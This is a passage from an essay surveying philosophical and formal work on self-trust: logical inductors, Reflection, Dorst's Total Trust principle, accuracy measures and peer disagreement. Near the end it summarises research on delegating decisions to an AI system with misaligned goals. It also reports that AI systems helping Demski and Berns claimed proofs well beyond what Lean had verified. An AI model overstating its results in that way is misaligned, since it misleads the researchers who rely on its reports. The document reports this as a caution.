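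The logical inductor keeps approximate versions of both. Its price for the sentence approaches 50 cents, and it can't predict which side of 50 cents the price will be on. The self-trust theorem still holds because its full version replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1. Suppose the weight rises evenly from 0 at a later credence of 0.5 to 1 at 0.6. A later credence of 0.501, which makes the sentence false, then gets a weight of only 0.01. With a sharp threshold, that credence would count in full, and trust would fail about half the time.

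Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had used the same idea three years earlier. Their scheme concerns present credences and requires that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

In words, if the reasoner's credence in φ lies between a and b, the reasoner is certain that its credence lies between them. They proved that some coherent credences satisfy this condition for every sentence and every pair of fractions a and b. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a reasoner can talk about its own credences in a way it can't talk about truth.

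For a sentence that amounts to "my credence in this sentence is below 0.5", the scheme gives a credence of exactly 0.5. The reasoner is certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or in any narrower range around 0.5. But it isn't certain that its credence is exactly 0.5, because then it would be certain that the sentence is false. The proof shows that such credences exist but gives no way to compute them. The logical inductor is computable, but on any given day its estimates of its own credences are only approximate. The idea also applies to credences it hasn't formed yet.

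### How long the trust takes to arrive

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit, and they give no useful guide to how many days are enough. If every price were set to zero on day 23, the result would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one day of bad prices. So the theorems alone give no reason to trust an inductor's prices tomorrow, or even a thousand days from now.

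The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, adds that the way the algorithm updates its credences is not very transparent. The woman can say she became more confident because 11 and 13 don't divide 8,051, but the inductor's credence changes because a search through possible prices came out differently, and it may be hard to find anything that looks like a reason in that.

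The inductor also never decides whether to think; it gets more computing time each day and uses it. It doesn't choose which sentences deserve attention or weigh ten minutes of arithmetic against the price of a ticket. So it avoids the worry about idle thinking partly because it has no choice. Still, its trust gives it no reason to stop, because it trusts the outcome of more thinking.

### The final credences

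The inductor comes to trust the axioms it reasons from, up to a point. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a million symbols, or than any other length it can compute. But it never approaches certainty that there is no contradiction of *any* length, because the axioms don't prove this. (Löb's theorem has the same consequence for a reasoner that accepts only proofs.)

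A logical inductor can become practically certain of a statement while doubting that its final credence in it, the one its prices settle on, will be 1. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) gives the example of an inductor with an added instruction to set every credence to zero permanently if the theorem prover ever finds a contradiction in the axioms. If the axioms are consistent, the inductor never carries out this instruction, and its credence in a trivial truth, such as "8,051 is prime or it isn't", approaches 1. But it can prove that its final credence in that truth will be 1 if the axioms are consistent and 0 if they aren't. The final credence it expects therefore equals its credence that the axioms are consistent, which stays below 1.

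The trading argument for self-trust doesn't apply to final credences. A trader that promises to pay the day-m price can do so once day m arrives, but there may never be a day on which anyone can work out the final price. Garrabrant asked whether some other inductor over Peano arithmetic would trust its final credences, and left the question open. One reader proposed a construction but then withdrew a step of the proof.

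An efficient trader could exploit a reasoner that used the final credences as its prices from the first day and never changed them, even though those credences are coherent and give 1 to every theorem and 0 to everything the axioms refute.

Leaving aside the requirement of smoothness, suppose that prices never change and that a trader can bet on a series of coin tosses that the axioms do not constrain. On day n, the trader finds the lower-priced result of the first toss, then the less likely result of the second given the first, and so on up to the nth toss. It buys one share in that whole sequence, which pays $1 if the sequence occurs. The share costs at most 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second and 12.5 cents on the third, and this limit keeps halving, so the trader never spends more than $1 in total. Because the prices never change, each day's sequence continues the one from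 the day before. No theorem will ever rule out any of these sequences, so it remains possible that every share pays. After a thousand days, the trader might be worth about $1,000.

A real inductor's prices keep changing, so the unlikely sequence a trader picks today may not extend the one it picked yesterday. If the trader instead commits in advance to a sequence it can compute, such as all heads, that sequence's price never falls towards zero, so its shares don't stay cheap.

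Some people who work on logical induction find this troubling. If thinking is supposed to lead towards the best available opinions, it seems wrong that a reasoner could reach them and still fail the test of rationality. Others find it puzzling but harmless, because an inductor still trusts its later opinions over its present ones, which captures a good part of the idea that thinking leads towards better opinions. One can also weaken the test so that fixed credences sometimes pass. According to an unpublished proof, mostly Eisenstat's, this makes little difference to the reasoners that matter, because any method of setting prices that passes the weaker test with *every* theorem prover also passes the original test.

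I find the second view more convincing. Fixed credences can pass the weaker test only if they are tailored to one particular theorem prover. A reasoner that has to work with any theorem prover must be able to learn from what the prover proves. But the result does mean that when an inductor trusts its later credences, it isn't trusting a final set of opinions that it could adopt in place of further thinking.

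### Traders as theories

The market can also serve as a model of scientific inquiry, with traders in place of theories. A standard Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything that might be observed. A trader can limit its bets to areas where it has something to offer, just as a theory of the tides makes predictions about harbours and none about inheritance. Several traders can therefore be useful in different areas without any of them being the whole truth. A trader can even make money without an opinion about what is true, by exploiting an inconsistency between two prices, much as a critic can find a contradiction in a theory without having a better one.

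Traders also make money only by betting before the answer is known, so a trader earns nothing by explaining a theorem after it has been proved. But scientists sometimes give a theory credit for explaining what they already knew. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, and they counted the explanation as strong evidence for the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues list this use of old evidence among the things a good reasoner should be able to do, and say it is unclear whether their inductor can.

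In the 2016 algorithm, a trader's wealth is not a very good measure of how far we should trust the theory it represents. The algorithm divides up the budgets in a largely arbitrary way, and many other divisions would work just as well. It also never drops a trader for doing badly, whereas a scientist would eventually stop using a method that kept giving wrong answers.

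## Can an agent unsure of its own rationality be guided by its own opinions?

The woman has gone through the shop's books and is 70 percent confident that it made a profit in March. She knows how confident she is, but she is less sure that 70 percent is the right level of confidence given the books. Perhaps the figures support 80 percent and she is being timid, or they support 60 percent and she is being hopeful.

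Philosophers call credences like hers modest, meaning they leave some chance that other credences are the rational ones. The pilot Amelia's credences about her fuel were also modest.

### Two spoons

Dorst, in *Evidence* (2020), gives a reason to think that people should sometimes be modest. You look at two spoons of nearly the same length and are 70 percent confident that the top one is longer, which is in fact what your evidence supports. Then you learn that your colleague Disa, who has the same evidence, is less confident. It seems that this should make you less confident. But if you were certain that the evidence supported 70 percent confidence, you would conclude only that Disa had misjudged it. Since she has no other information about the spoons, you would learn nothing about them from her mistake. Her opinion should lower your confidence only if you think that you may have misjudged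 the evidence yourself.

Some philosophers reject the premise. They think a person who has judged the evidence correctly may ignore a colleague who has misjudged it, much as others think Amelia may keep her confidence about the fuel.

Disa's opinion should affect your confidence that the top spoon is longer, as well as your view of the evidence. It would be odd to say, "I now doubt that the evidence supports confidence in the top spoon, but I'm as confident as ever that it's longer." So Dorst looks for a rule that lets people doubt their own rationality but requires that doubt to affect their other opinions.

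He assumes that a person's evidence determines a single rational credence in each claim. He treats this as a simplification. Philosophers who think the same evidence can support different opinions would reject it. We can write C for the woman's own credences and R for the rational ones, whatever they are. If she is rational, C and R are the same, but she may not know that they are.

### Three lines against Reflection

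The obvious rule is to treat the rational credences as Reflection treats one's later ones. Given that the rational credences are some particular set ρ, she should adopt ρ:

C(A | R = ρ) = ρ(A).

This rule contradicts itself if ρ is modest and she thinks ρ might be the rational credences. Let A be the claim "R = ρ".

1. Given that R = ρ, her credence that R = ρ is 1.
2. Since ρ is modest, ρ gives "R = ρ" a credence below 1.
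3. By Reflection, her credence in step 1 should equal ρ's credence in step 2, so it would have to be both 1 and less than 1.

Dorst gives an example in which you are sure that either you or your colleague Imani has judged the evidence rationally. Imani is certain that she has, while you think the chances are even. Suppose the rational credence in "Imani is the rational one" is 0.5. You have that credence and she doesn't, so you must be the rational one. Your credence that Imani is the rational one should therefore drop to 0, but Reflection requires you to keep it at 0.5.

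Reflection fails here because the supposition contains news. Someone with credences ρ doesn't know that they are the rational ones, and might think differently if she found out. A popular repair, called New Reflection, takes this into account:

C(A | R = ρ) = ρ(A | R = ρ).

In words, given that certain credences are the rational ones, she should adopt the opinions that someone with those credences would have after learning that they were rational. In the Imani case, this gives the right answer, 0.

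### An adviser who always picks the wrong bet

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) accept that deferring to someone requires New Reflection but show that it isn't enough. To adapt their example, suppose the rational credence that the shop made a profit is 0.2 if it did and 0.8 if it didn't. The woman knows this, and her own credence in a profit is 0.5.

The woman satisfies New Reflection. Given that the rational credence is 0.2, she can infer that there was a profit, so her credence becomes 1. Someone whose credence was 0.2 would infer the same on learning that 0.2 was rational. But the woman would be foolish to follow the rational credences, because if she used them to choose a side of an even bet, she would be certain to choose the wrong one. Comparing averages doesn't reveal the problem either, because the average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5, the same as her own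 credence.

Dorst describes a case in which Sybil and Phan know that exactly one of them has judged the evidence rationally. Each is 90 percent confident that the other is the rational one. So whichever of them is rational, the rational opinion favors the wrong person. Phan can see this, and he has no good answer when asked why he should want to be rational about which of them it is. Dorst concludes that a theory of rationality shouldn't allow such cases.

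One could object that being rational sometimes leaves you worse off. If somebody threatens to empty your bank account unless you believe something absurd, you may do better by being irrational. Dorst replies that in such a case somebody punishes you for being rational, whereas nobody punishes Phan. All his options are worth exactly what they were worth before, and he loses money only because the rational credences lead him to choose the worst one.

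### Learning that the evidence supports at least this much

Dorst's own rule depends on a difference between two kinds of news. Learning that the rational credence in a claim is exactly 0.5 can count against the claim, if you thought it might be higher. This happened with Imani, where the rational credence was either 0.5 or 1. But if rational credences tend to be higher for truths than for falsehoods, learning that the rational credence is *at least* 0.5 never counts against the claim. So someone who learns this can safely be at least that confident:

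C(A | R(A) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Dorst calls this Simple Trust. The logical inductor's self-trust theorem has almost the same form, with later credences in place of the rational ones. His full principle, Trust, requires the same thing after any further information B:

C(A | B and R(A | B) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Applying Simple Trust to the opposite claim gives a matching rule for "at most", but the two rules together still don't imply Reflection. Given that the rational credence in Imani is at least 0.5, you should stay at 0.5, and given that it is at most 0.5, you should drop to 0. Both answers obey the rules, but Reflection would require 0.5 in the second case.

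Trust also limits how far self-doubt can lower confidence. Suppose the woman is rational and 90 percent confident that the rational credence in a profit is at least 0.9. Then her credence in a profit must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Multiplying doubts in Hume's way made 0.81 her new credence, but here it is only the minimum.

The limit applies in the other direction too. If her credence in a profit is only 0.1, she can't think there's more than a one-in-nine chance that her credence should be 0.9 or higher. So she can't be nearly sure there was no profit while thinking her evidence probably supports being nearly sure there was one.

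### Any quantity, any decision

According to a principle Dorst calls Value, a person facing any choice should expect to do at least as well by letting the rational credences determine her choice as by picking an option herself. Value implies Trust. Dorst conjectured that Trust also implies Value and proved it for one class of cases, but he and his co-authors reported in the later paper that the conjecture is false in general.

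Their counterexample has three possibilities, to which the woman gives credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A gamble pays 29 in the first, and costs her 3 in the second and 13 in the third. By her own credences it is worth

0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26,

so she should refuse it. The rational credences might be any of three sets. By all of them the gamble is worth something, from 0.3 up to 6.9, so they would accept it whichever set is the right one. She wouldn't want to leave this decision to them, although she satisfies Trust for every single claim. The gamble's value depends on all three credences at once, and Trust constrains only her credence in one claim at a time.

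Dorst and colleagues therefore extend the principle from claims to quantities, such as the shop's profit in dollars or what a gamble pays. A person's estimate of a quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by her credences. If E_C is her estimate and E_R the rational one, Total Trust requires that for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E_C(X | E_R(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The woman violates this for the gamble. She already knows that the rational estimate is at least 0.3, so supposing this doesn't change her own estimate of −0.26.

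Dorst and colleagues prove that Total Trust is equivalent to each of two other conditions, assuming that there are finitely many possibilities and that all the credences are precise and coherent:

- **Decisions.** For every finite set of options, she expects to do at least as well by letting the rational credences choose as by taking any particular option. Her own values determine what each option is worth, and the rational credences choose whatever has the highest expected value.
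- **Accuracy.** For every quantity and every proper scoring rule for estimates of it, she expects the rational estimate to score at least as well as hers. She expects it to score strictly better unless she is certain that the two are the same. (The score must also vary smoothly with the estimate, in a technical sense.)

A simple example shows why part of the first result holds. Suppose Total Trust fails because the woman values a gamble at only 8 on the supposition that the rational estimate of it is at least 10. She can have either the gamble or a fixed sum just below 10. If the sum is close enough to 10, someone with the rational credences would choose the gamble exactly when they valued it at 10 or more. In those cases the woman values it at only 8 on average, so she expects to do better by taking the fixed sum than by following the rational credences.

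The accuracy result holds only for rules that score estimates of quantities. Levinstein had already proved that if the rules score only credences in particular claims, expecting the rational credences to be more accurate by every standard proper rule is equivalent only to Simple Trust.

The Brier score alone doesn't even guarantee that. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the woman gives 0.4 to a profit, 0.1 to breaking even and 0.5 to a loss. An adviser will have credence 0.9 in a profit if the shop made one or broke even, and 0.4 if it made a loss. She expects a Brier penalty of 0.165 for the adviser's credence and 0.24 for her own. But if someone offers a ticket for 0.85 that pays 1 if there was a profit, an adviser with credence 0.9 will buy it. The woman thinks a profit is only 80 percent likely in those cases, so she wouldn't want the adviser to decide. To expect better decisions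 of every kind, she has to expect better accuracy by every proper scoring rule.

### A modest case

Total Trust is possible when the rational credences are modest. Suppose the rational credence in a profit is 0.9 if there was one and 0.2 if there wasn't, and the woman starts at 0.5. Both rational credences are modest. For example, someone at 0.9 thinks there is a 10 percent chance that there was no profit and that the rational credence is therefore 0.2.

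Reflection fails here, because given that the rational credence is 0.9, the woman can be certain of a profit. She also expects the rational credence to be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, while her own is 0.5. But the rational credence is closer to the truth than hers in both cases, and she expects a Brier penalty of 0.025 for it and 0.25 for her own. Going by her own credence, she would refuse to pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if there was a profit. If she followed the rational credence instead, she would buy the ticket only if there had been a profit, so she expects to gain 0.2 by following it.

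Dorst and colleagues also show which credences can play this role. Each possible set of rational credences must be an average of what someone with those credences would think on learning that they were rational and the other sets she thinks might be rational instead. In this case, 0.9 meets the condition because it is seven-eighths of the way from 0.2 to 1. In the case where following the rational credences always meant choosing the wrong bet, 0.2 would have to be an average of 1 and 0.8, which is impossible because both are larger.

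This suggests that a person like Amelia might combine her calculation with her doubts about it by compromising between what she would think without those doubts and the opinions she perhaps should have had. The theorem doesn't fix the weights in this compromise, so it doesn't determine how much confidence she should lose. Under the theorem, she could rely almost entirely on her own calculation or give it hardly any weight.

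The woman's own credence must also be an average of the possible rational ones. In the modest case, it can be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. If it were 0.95, she would want to buy a ticket for 0.92, which she would not buy if she had either of the possible rational credences.

Suppose she is in fact rational and has credence 0.9. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that her credence ought to be 0.2, but she would let any decision be made for her using the rational credences, whatever they are. Because she is rational, those are her own credences, so in that sense she can doubt her rationality and still be guided by her own opinions.

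But she trusts whatever her evidence supports, which may not be what she thinks it supports. If her credence is 0.9 when it ought to be 0.2, she can still trust the rational credences completely, but she isn't following them. Dorst says explicitly that his principle concerns *successfully* doing what the evidence supports and leaves aside the risk of misreading it, which was Amelia's main worry.

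The principle is more useful when applied to later conclusions. R can stand for the credences the woman will actually have after an hour with the books, mistakes included. Total Trust then requires her to expect that she will make any decision at least as well with those credences as with her current ones. Dorst and colleagues suggest that a change of opinion must meet this condition to count as genuine learning. Reflection would be too strict, because an hour of honest work may well leave her unsure whether she has reached the right credence.

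### The overconfident forecaster

Most people trust someone else's judgment only on some questions. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) describes complete deference on one topic, where the writer's probability for rain, given that the local forecaster's is 60 percent, is also 60 percent. *Local Trust*, an online essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, shows that someone can let a forecaster make all her bets on rain without matching the forecaster's credences in this way.

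The forecaster is called Alice, and you know the following about her.

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 of days | always |
| 0.75 | 1/3 of days | 70 percent |
| 0.25 | 2/5 of days | 25 percent |
| 0 | 1/5 of days | never |

Before you hear from Alice, your credence in rain is 40 percent. She is overconfident on the days when she says 75 percent, so if you heard that number, your credence should rise only to 70 percent. This violates Reflection. But if you learn only that she is *at least* 75 percent confident, the days when she is certain also count, and they offset her overconfidence. She is at least that confident on 40 percent of all days, and on 30 percent of all days she is that confident and it rains, so your credence should be 0.3/0.4, or 75 percent.

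Suppose you can buy a ticket for $72 that pays $100 if it rains. By yourself you would refuse, because you think it is worth $40. Alice would buy it whenever her credence is 0.75 or 1. On the 75 percent days she loses you $2 on average, and on the days when she is certain she gains you $28. Over all days, that comes to an average gain of

28 × 1/15 − 2 × 1/3 = $1.20.

So you should let her decide about this ticket, even though you know she will usually be wrong to buy it. This is true at any other price too, though at some prices you may be indifferent.

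You would do better still if Alice told you her credence and you made the decision yourself. You would then buy only when she was certain, for an average gain of about $1.87. So you can trust someone's judgement above your own and still improve on it. The woman could treat her own later opinions the same way. If she knows that the totals she is 75 percent sure of are right only 70 percent of the time, she can still let her later self handle the accounts, but she can do better by correcting for the overconfidence.

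Your trust in Alice would fail if the bets could depend on her credences as well as on the weather. Suppose the seller of the $72 ticket promises a refund unless Alice's credence is exactly 0.75. Alice would still buy it, but you would only lose by it. Since she is certain of her own credences, letting her make bets like this as well would require Reflection, which isn't needed if she bets only on rain.

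Dorst and colleagues prove the link between trust and accuracy for single quantities, so it holds for limited trust too. They prove only one direction of the link between trust and decisions: if you would let someone make every decision that depends on a certain question, then you totally trust them on that question. The converse is still a conjecture.

### A clock without minute marks

Total Trust implies positive access, a principle that many philosophers reject. It says that if it is rational to be certain of something, it is also rational to be certain that this certainty is rational. To see why Total Trust implies this, suppose the woman were certain of a claim but thought there was some chance that the rational credence in it was lower. On the supposition that it was lower, she would still be certain of the claim, but Total Trust would require her to be less confident.

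An example like one of Timothy Williamson's makes this look too strict. The woman glances at a clock face with no minute marks. Her eyesight lets her place the minute hand to within one minute on either side, so if it points to 20, she can be certain that it points to 19, 20 or 21. But for all she knows, it points to 21, in which case she should be certain only that it points to 20, 21 or 22. So she is rightly certain that it points to 19, 20 or 21, but she can't be certain that she should be.

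The same clock is also a problem for anyone who gives up Total Trust. She is asked whether the hand is on an even minute. If it points to 20, her three possibilities are 19, 20 and 21, so her credence in "even" should be 1/3. If it points to 21, her credence should be 2/3. The rational credence is always on the wrong side of one half, and she can work this out without knowing where the hand is. Dorst thinks that natural models of this kind go wrong for this reason, and that it is worth accepting positive access to avoid the problem.

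Williamson and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio would rather allow a person's opinions to conflict with her views about what is rational. It seems to me that limited eyesight could give somebody evidence like this, and that no principle can prevent it. If so, not every rational agent has to satisfy Total Trust. We could still use it to identify when an agent has good reason to let its rational credences guide it, and in the clock case the agent would lack that reason.

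A different objection uses bets. The woman in the earlier example now has credence 0.5 that there was a profit, and will have credence 0.9 if there was one and 0.2 if there wasn't. A bookmaker buys a ticket on a profit from her for 0.5, and later sells it back at the highest price she will pay. She expects to pay 0.55 on average, so she expects to lose 0.05, even though she totally trusts her later credences. Williamson and Nilanjan Das have both described losses of this sort, and Das showed that some modest agents can face sure losses.

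Dorst and colleagues reply that the bookmaker changes the price to suit her credence instead of offering her one fixed bet. If he had to name a single price in advance, say 0.6, she would buy the ticket back only if there had been a profit, and would gain 0.2 on average. They prove more generally that nobody can guarantee her a loss with fixed offers she is free to decline. They doubt that losses under adjustable prices show any irrationality, but admit the question needs more discussion. Since real sellers sometimes charge what a customer is willing to pay, the loss may matter to her even if it isn't her fault.

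### Trusting another reasoner

So far the trusted credences have always served the woman's own goals. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study delegation to an AI system that may have different goals. They assume that both parties maximise expected utility, that the system is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that there is a rich enough variety of possible acts. Under these assumptions, a person should be willing to delegate every decision only if the system shares every strict preference she would have after learning its beliefs and values.

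Delegating a single kind of decision requires much less. In one of their examples, someone can open a box that is equally likely to be worth −5, 3 or 8 to her. Deciding alone, she would open it, for an expected value of 2. Her adviser can rule out one of the two wrong amounts before deciding. If the adviser wanted just what she wants, delegating would be worth about 2.33 to her. But opening the box is equally likely to be worth 4 more or 3 less to the adviser than to her. The adviser therefore sometimes opens it when she would want it shut, and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it open. Delegating would then get her only about 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself. If opening the box were instead worth only 0.5 more or less to the adviser than to her, the adviser would make exactly the choices she wanted, and she should delegate.

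Demski puts the question in terms of two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of AI, and asks when one should trust the other. In 2026 he and Anson Berns began trying to extend the results about Total Trust to this setting. The original theorems assume coherent credences over finitely many possibilities, while an inductor has credences in infinitely many sentences and becomes coherent only in the limit.

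The inductor's self-trust theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because the argument for it relies on a trader profiting by selling its share at the inductor's own later price. If a different inductor sets that price, the first inductor needn't pay it.

Demski presents this work as unvetted. AI systems did much of the mathematics and wrote proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. When he released the notes, he had not read the Lean proofs or even the statements of the theorems. He and Berns had already found several large gaps between what the systems claimed and what Lean had verified. The set-up also ignores self-fulfilling predictions. He adds that even a correct proof wouldn't show that two inductors are a good model of people and AI systems.

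## Is trust a value to be weighed against accuracy?

Dorst and colleagues proved that if an agent totally trusts its later credences, it expects them to be more accurate than its present ones. So trust may be just a by-product of seeking accuracy. But Reflection and Total Trust look like rules that every rational agent has to obey, whatever it is seeking. And some philosophers think self-trust is good in itself, even when it leads a person away from the truth.

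These views differ on what someone should do if she could make her opinions more accurate by trusting herself less. If trust is a by-product, she should aim for accuracy and let trust follow. If it is a rule, the conflict is a sign that she has made a mistake. If it is a value of its own, she has to decide how much accuracy to give up for it.

### The trust that comes free

Suppose an agent has credence p in some claim and considers switching to another credence, x. The Brier penalty it expects for x is

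p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

The first part of the result is the same for every x, and the second part is zero if x equals p and positive otherwise. So a coherent agent expects its own credence to do best under the Brier score.

In 1971 David Lewis called a method of forming opinions immodest if someone using it to estimate accuracy would rate no rival method as more accurate. He thought it unreasonable to adopt any other kind. A person can be immodest in Lewis's sense and also modest in another sense, meaning unsure whether her credences are the rational ones. The woman who is 70 percent confident that the shop made a profit may doubt that 70 percent is the right figure and still expect a lower penalty for 0.7 than for 0.6 or 0.8.

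Christensen (2026) points out in *Thoroughly Modest Believing* that immodesty depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, so that the rational credence in heads is 0.6. If inaccuracy were the distance between a credence and the truth, someone with credence 0.6 would expect that credence to be off by 0.48 and a credence of 1 to be off by only 0.4. She would then expect to become more accurate by becoming certain of heads, which is absurd advice. Squaring the distance removes this problem.

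Immodesty gives everybody some trust in their present conclusions, including people who shouldn't have any. A man who is 99 percent sure that the earth is flat expects a penalty of about 0.01 for his own credence, 0.25 for someone who is 50 percent sure, and 0.97 for someone who is 99 percent sure that it isn't flat. He calculates these penalties correctly, but he uses his own credence to do so, so the results can't be a reason to hold it.

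Immodesty also favours opinions close to one's own over rational ones. Horowitz (2013), in *Immoderately rational*, imagines a pamphlet offering a birthday present for your little brother. Technicians will gently scramble his brains so that he believes what his evidence supports. This sounds like an improvement, and immodesty explains why if the evidence supports exactly one credence and you already have it. If that credence is 0.8, you expect him to incur a penalty of 0.16 after the treatment, and a larger one if he ends up with any other credence.

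But suppose the evidence permits any credence from 0.5 to 0.8. The treatment could leave him at 0.5, for which you expect a penalty of 0.25. You would expect a penalty of only about 0.16 if he had an *irrational* credence of 0.85. Horowitz argues that people who accept this limited leeway have trouble explaining why rationality is worth having. According to an abstract on PhilPeople, she has also proposed a different measure, on which credences are accurate insofar as they license true educated guesses. On this measure too, a rational agent considers her own credences the best ones to guess with.

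A person in a group may have reason not to use the method she thinks best. Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that people with limited abilities who work together, such as jurors, needn't think their own standards are among the most truth-conducive available. A little arithmetic makes this plausible. If five jurors use a method that is right 80 percent of the time, and they all make the same mistakes, their majority verdict is also right 80 percent of the time. If they use five different methods, each right only 70 percent of the time but with independent errors, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. In the second case, each juror should trust the jury's process more than her own verdict.

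### Right rather than rational

Immodesty might still help people who doubt their own rules of reasoning. Many philosophers hold that a person should become less confident when equally capable people disagree with her. Equally capable philosophers disagree with that view, though, so it seems to require its own defenders to doubt it. Adam Elga, drawing on Lewis, suggested exempting the view from itself. But its defenders reached it by the same kind of thinking they are supposed to distrust elsewhere, and Christensen finds it hard to see why it should get special treatment.

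He considers another way out. A student, Modini, is 95 percent confident of a philosophical claim, learns that experts are divided, and drops to 75 percent. Some senior students then persuade her that rational people ignore that sort of evidence. She now thinks her 75 percent confidence is probably irrational, but she keeps it because she expects to be more accurate that way.

Her answer is appealing, but Christensen doesn't think it can explain every such case. He imagines another student, Armod, who follows the same path and also accepts the seniors' theory that inaccuracy is plain distance from the truth. At 75 percent confidence, Armod expects to be off by 0.375, but expects a credence of 0.95 to be off by only 0.275. He can't defend his lower credence as more accurate, yet it is the right response to his evidence.

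Christensen concludes that a rational credence doesn't need support from the believer's thoughts about accuracy. Someone who has watched a die land on two in a sixth of its rolls should have a credence of 1/6 that it will land on two next time, even if she has never heard of Brier scores. If she has heard of them, she expects 1/6 to score best because it is her credence, not the other way round. So trust in a present conclusion is a by-product of having it, whether or not the agent was seeking accuracy when she reached it.

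Trust in later conclusions is harder to justify. The flat-earther can't use the same calculations to show that he will reason well next week, because he doesn't yet know which credences to put into them. He needs some view of how reliable his reasoning process is, and a record of his past opinions could show that this view is wrong.

### Trust as a rule

If trust is a rule, an agent can't gain accuracy by breaking it, any more than someone can make a sum more accurate by ignoring the carries. Van Fraassen treated Reflection as a rule of this kind, and Demski and colleagues look for agents that are never motivated to modify their later selves.

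A rule needs a scope, though. *Reflection and Disagreement* describes treating an adviser as a guru, which roughly means believing what you expect the adviser would believe if given your extra evidence. When the adviser is your own future self, this gives a version of Reflection that allows for forgetting. Suppose a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget his dinner. His later self would also be sure about the spaghetti if told about the plate in front of him now, so he can defer to that self without doubting what he is eating.

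This doesn't help the person who is about to take a drug that makes people think they can fly. She expects to lose her judgement, and telling her drugged self everything she knows wouldn't restore it, so she shouldn't treat that self as a guru. The rule describes what complete trust in a later self would require, but to decide whether to trust that self, she has to ask how reliable it will be. So even if trust is a rule, considerations of accuracy seem to determine when it applies.

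Elga also argues that you should give the conclusions of an equally good adviser the same weight as your own. If you didn't, you could note each disagreement, assume that the adviser had made most of the mistakes, and conclude that you were the better judge. This evidence would be as worthless as Roxanne's 100 successes with her petrol gauge. But giving equal weight to other people's conclusions can mean abandoning convictions that still look right to you, and some philosophers think that would be a loss.

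### Mike and Elinor

In an example Robert Pasnau gave in 2015, Mike thinks it is wrong to tax the wealthy to help the poor, while Elinor thinks doing so is among the most important things a government should do. Each has good reason to regard the other as about equally intelligent and well informed, and knows the other's reasons without finding them persuasive. Pasnau assumes that their total evidence requires both of them to suspend judgement, but he thinks it can be all right for them to keep their beliefs, because self-trust has a value that doesn't depend on reaching the truth.

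Pasnau's first piece of evidence is how philosophers talk about giving way. Those who resist it call it "spinelessness" or "servility", then argue that the evidence doesn't require it. He suspects that these words express what really bothers them, though he admits that the reaction may be just a deep-seated tendency towards irrationality.

Pasnau also argues that giving way would separate Elinor from her own judgement. If she saw some force in Mike's reasons, she could suspend judgement and still be following her own view of the matter. But she sees none, so to give his position equal weight she has to set aside how the question looks to her and take seriously a view whose merits she can't see. Pasnau thinks this separation is bad in itself, and that nobody should blame her for refusing it. He also thinks she can suspend judgement if she finds the argument from disagreement convincing, since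 she would then be trusting herself.

Self-trust carries much less weight in some disagreements. Kathrin and David, two backcountry skiers, dig a trench and find hard layers of snow between soft ones. They took the same avalanche course, but he remembers, correctly, that this means danger, and she remembers that it means the snow is stable. Clearly they should suspend judgement and probably turn back. Pasnau thinks this case differs from Mike's because Kathrin has nothing of herself invested in her memory, whereas Mike has thought about politics for years and cares about it deeply. He doesn't think the difference is that lives are at stake, because it would be just as silly to insist on one's own memory of a cupcake recipe.

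This explanation fits the cases, but it should worry anyone who wants accurate opinions. People are often worst at judging evidence about things they have a stake in. If self-trust becomes more valuable as that stake grows, people are most entitled to resist others where they may most need their help.

Someone might object that Mike would contradict himself, since he would have to think both that his view is probably true and that it has only an even chance of being true. Pasnau answers that Mike doesn't have to think his view has only an even chance. He only has to accept that he *would* give it an even chance if tracking the truth were all he cared about.

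But this makes it hard for Mike to see how much accuracy he loses by trusting himself. If he stays at 0.9 on questions where an impartial view of the evidence supports 0.5, then on that view his expected penalty is 0.41, whereas a credence of 0.5 would have given him 0.25. From his own credence of 0.9, however, he expects a penalty of only 0.09. Because he is immodest in Lewis's way, he no longer expects the loss once he decides to accept it. To weigh trust against accuracy, he has to calculate from the impartial view, which he then declines to adopt.

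Mike could perhaps avoid this drawback by arguing for his position without believing it. Pasnau thinks this is a poor substitute for belief. He says people admire a philosopher less when they learn that she doesn't believe the striking views she defends, and are disgusted by a dinner guest who starts a fierce political argument without meaning any of it. But the guest's fault is surely pretence, which Mike could avoid by saying, "This argument still convinces me when I look at it, but given who disagrees, I'd put it at fifty-fifty." He would still be reporting how things look to him.

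Pasnau's last case is a philosopher called Michael who believes he has solved the problem of induction. His colleagues all examine the argument and reject it, but he believes it for the rest of his career. After his death, everyone comes to agree that he was right. Pasnau is somewhat tempted to say that Michael knew the solution all along. That may be because he already knows how the story ends. If a hundred philosophers held out against all their colleagues, most of them would probably be wrong, and people would never celebrate them later.

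Pasnau applies the idea more widely in *Belief in a Fallen World*. He argues that in an ideal world people would have plenty of evidence and would believe what it supported, but that in this world people who want meaningful lives, especially religious ones, also need other strategies.

### Two lists of answers

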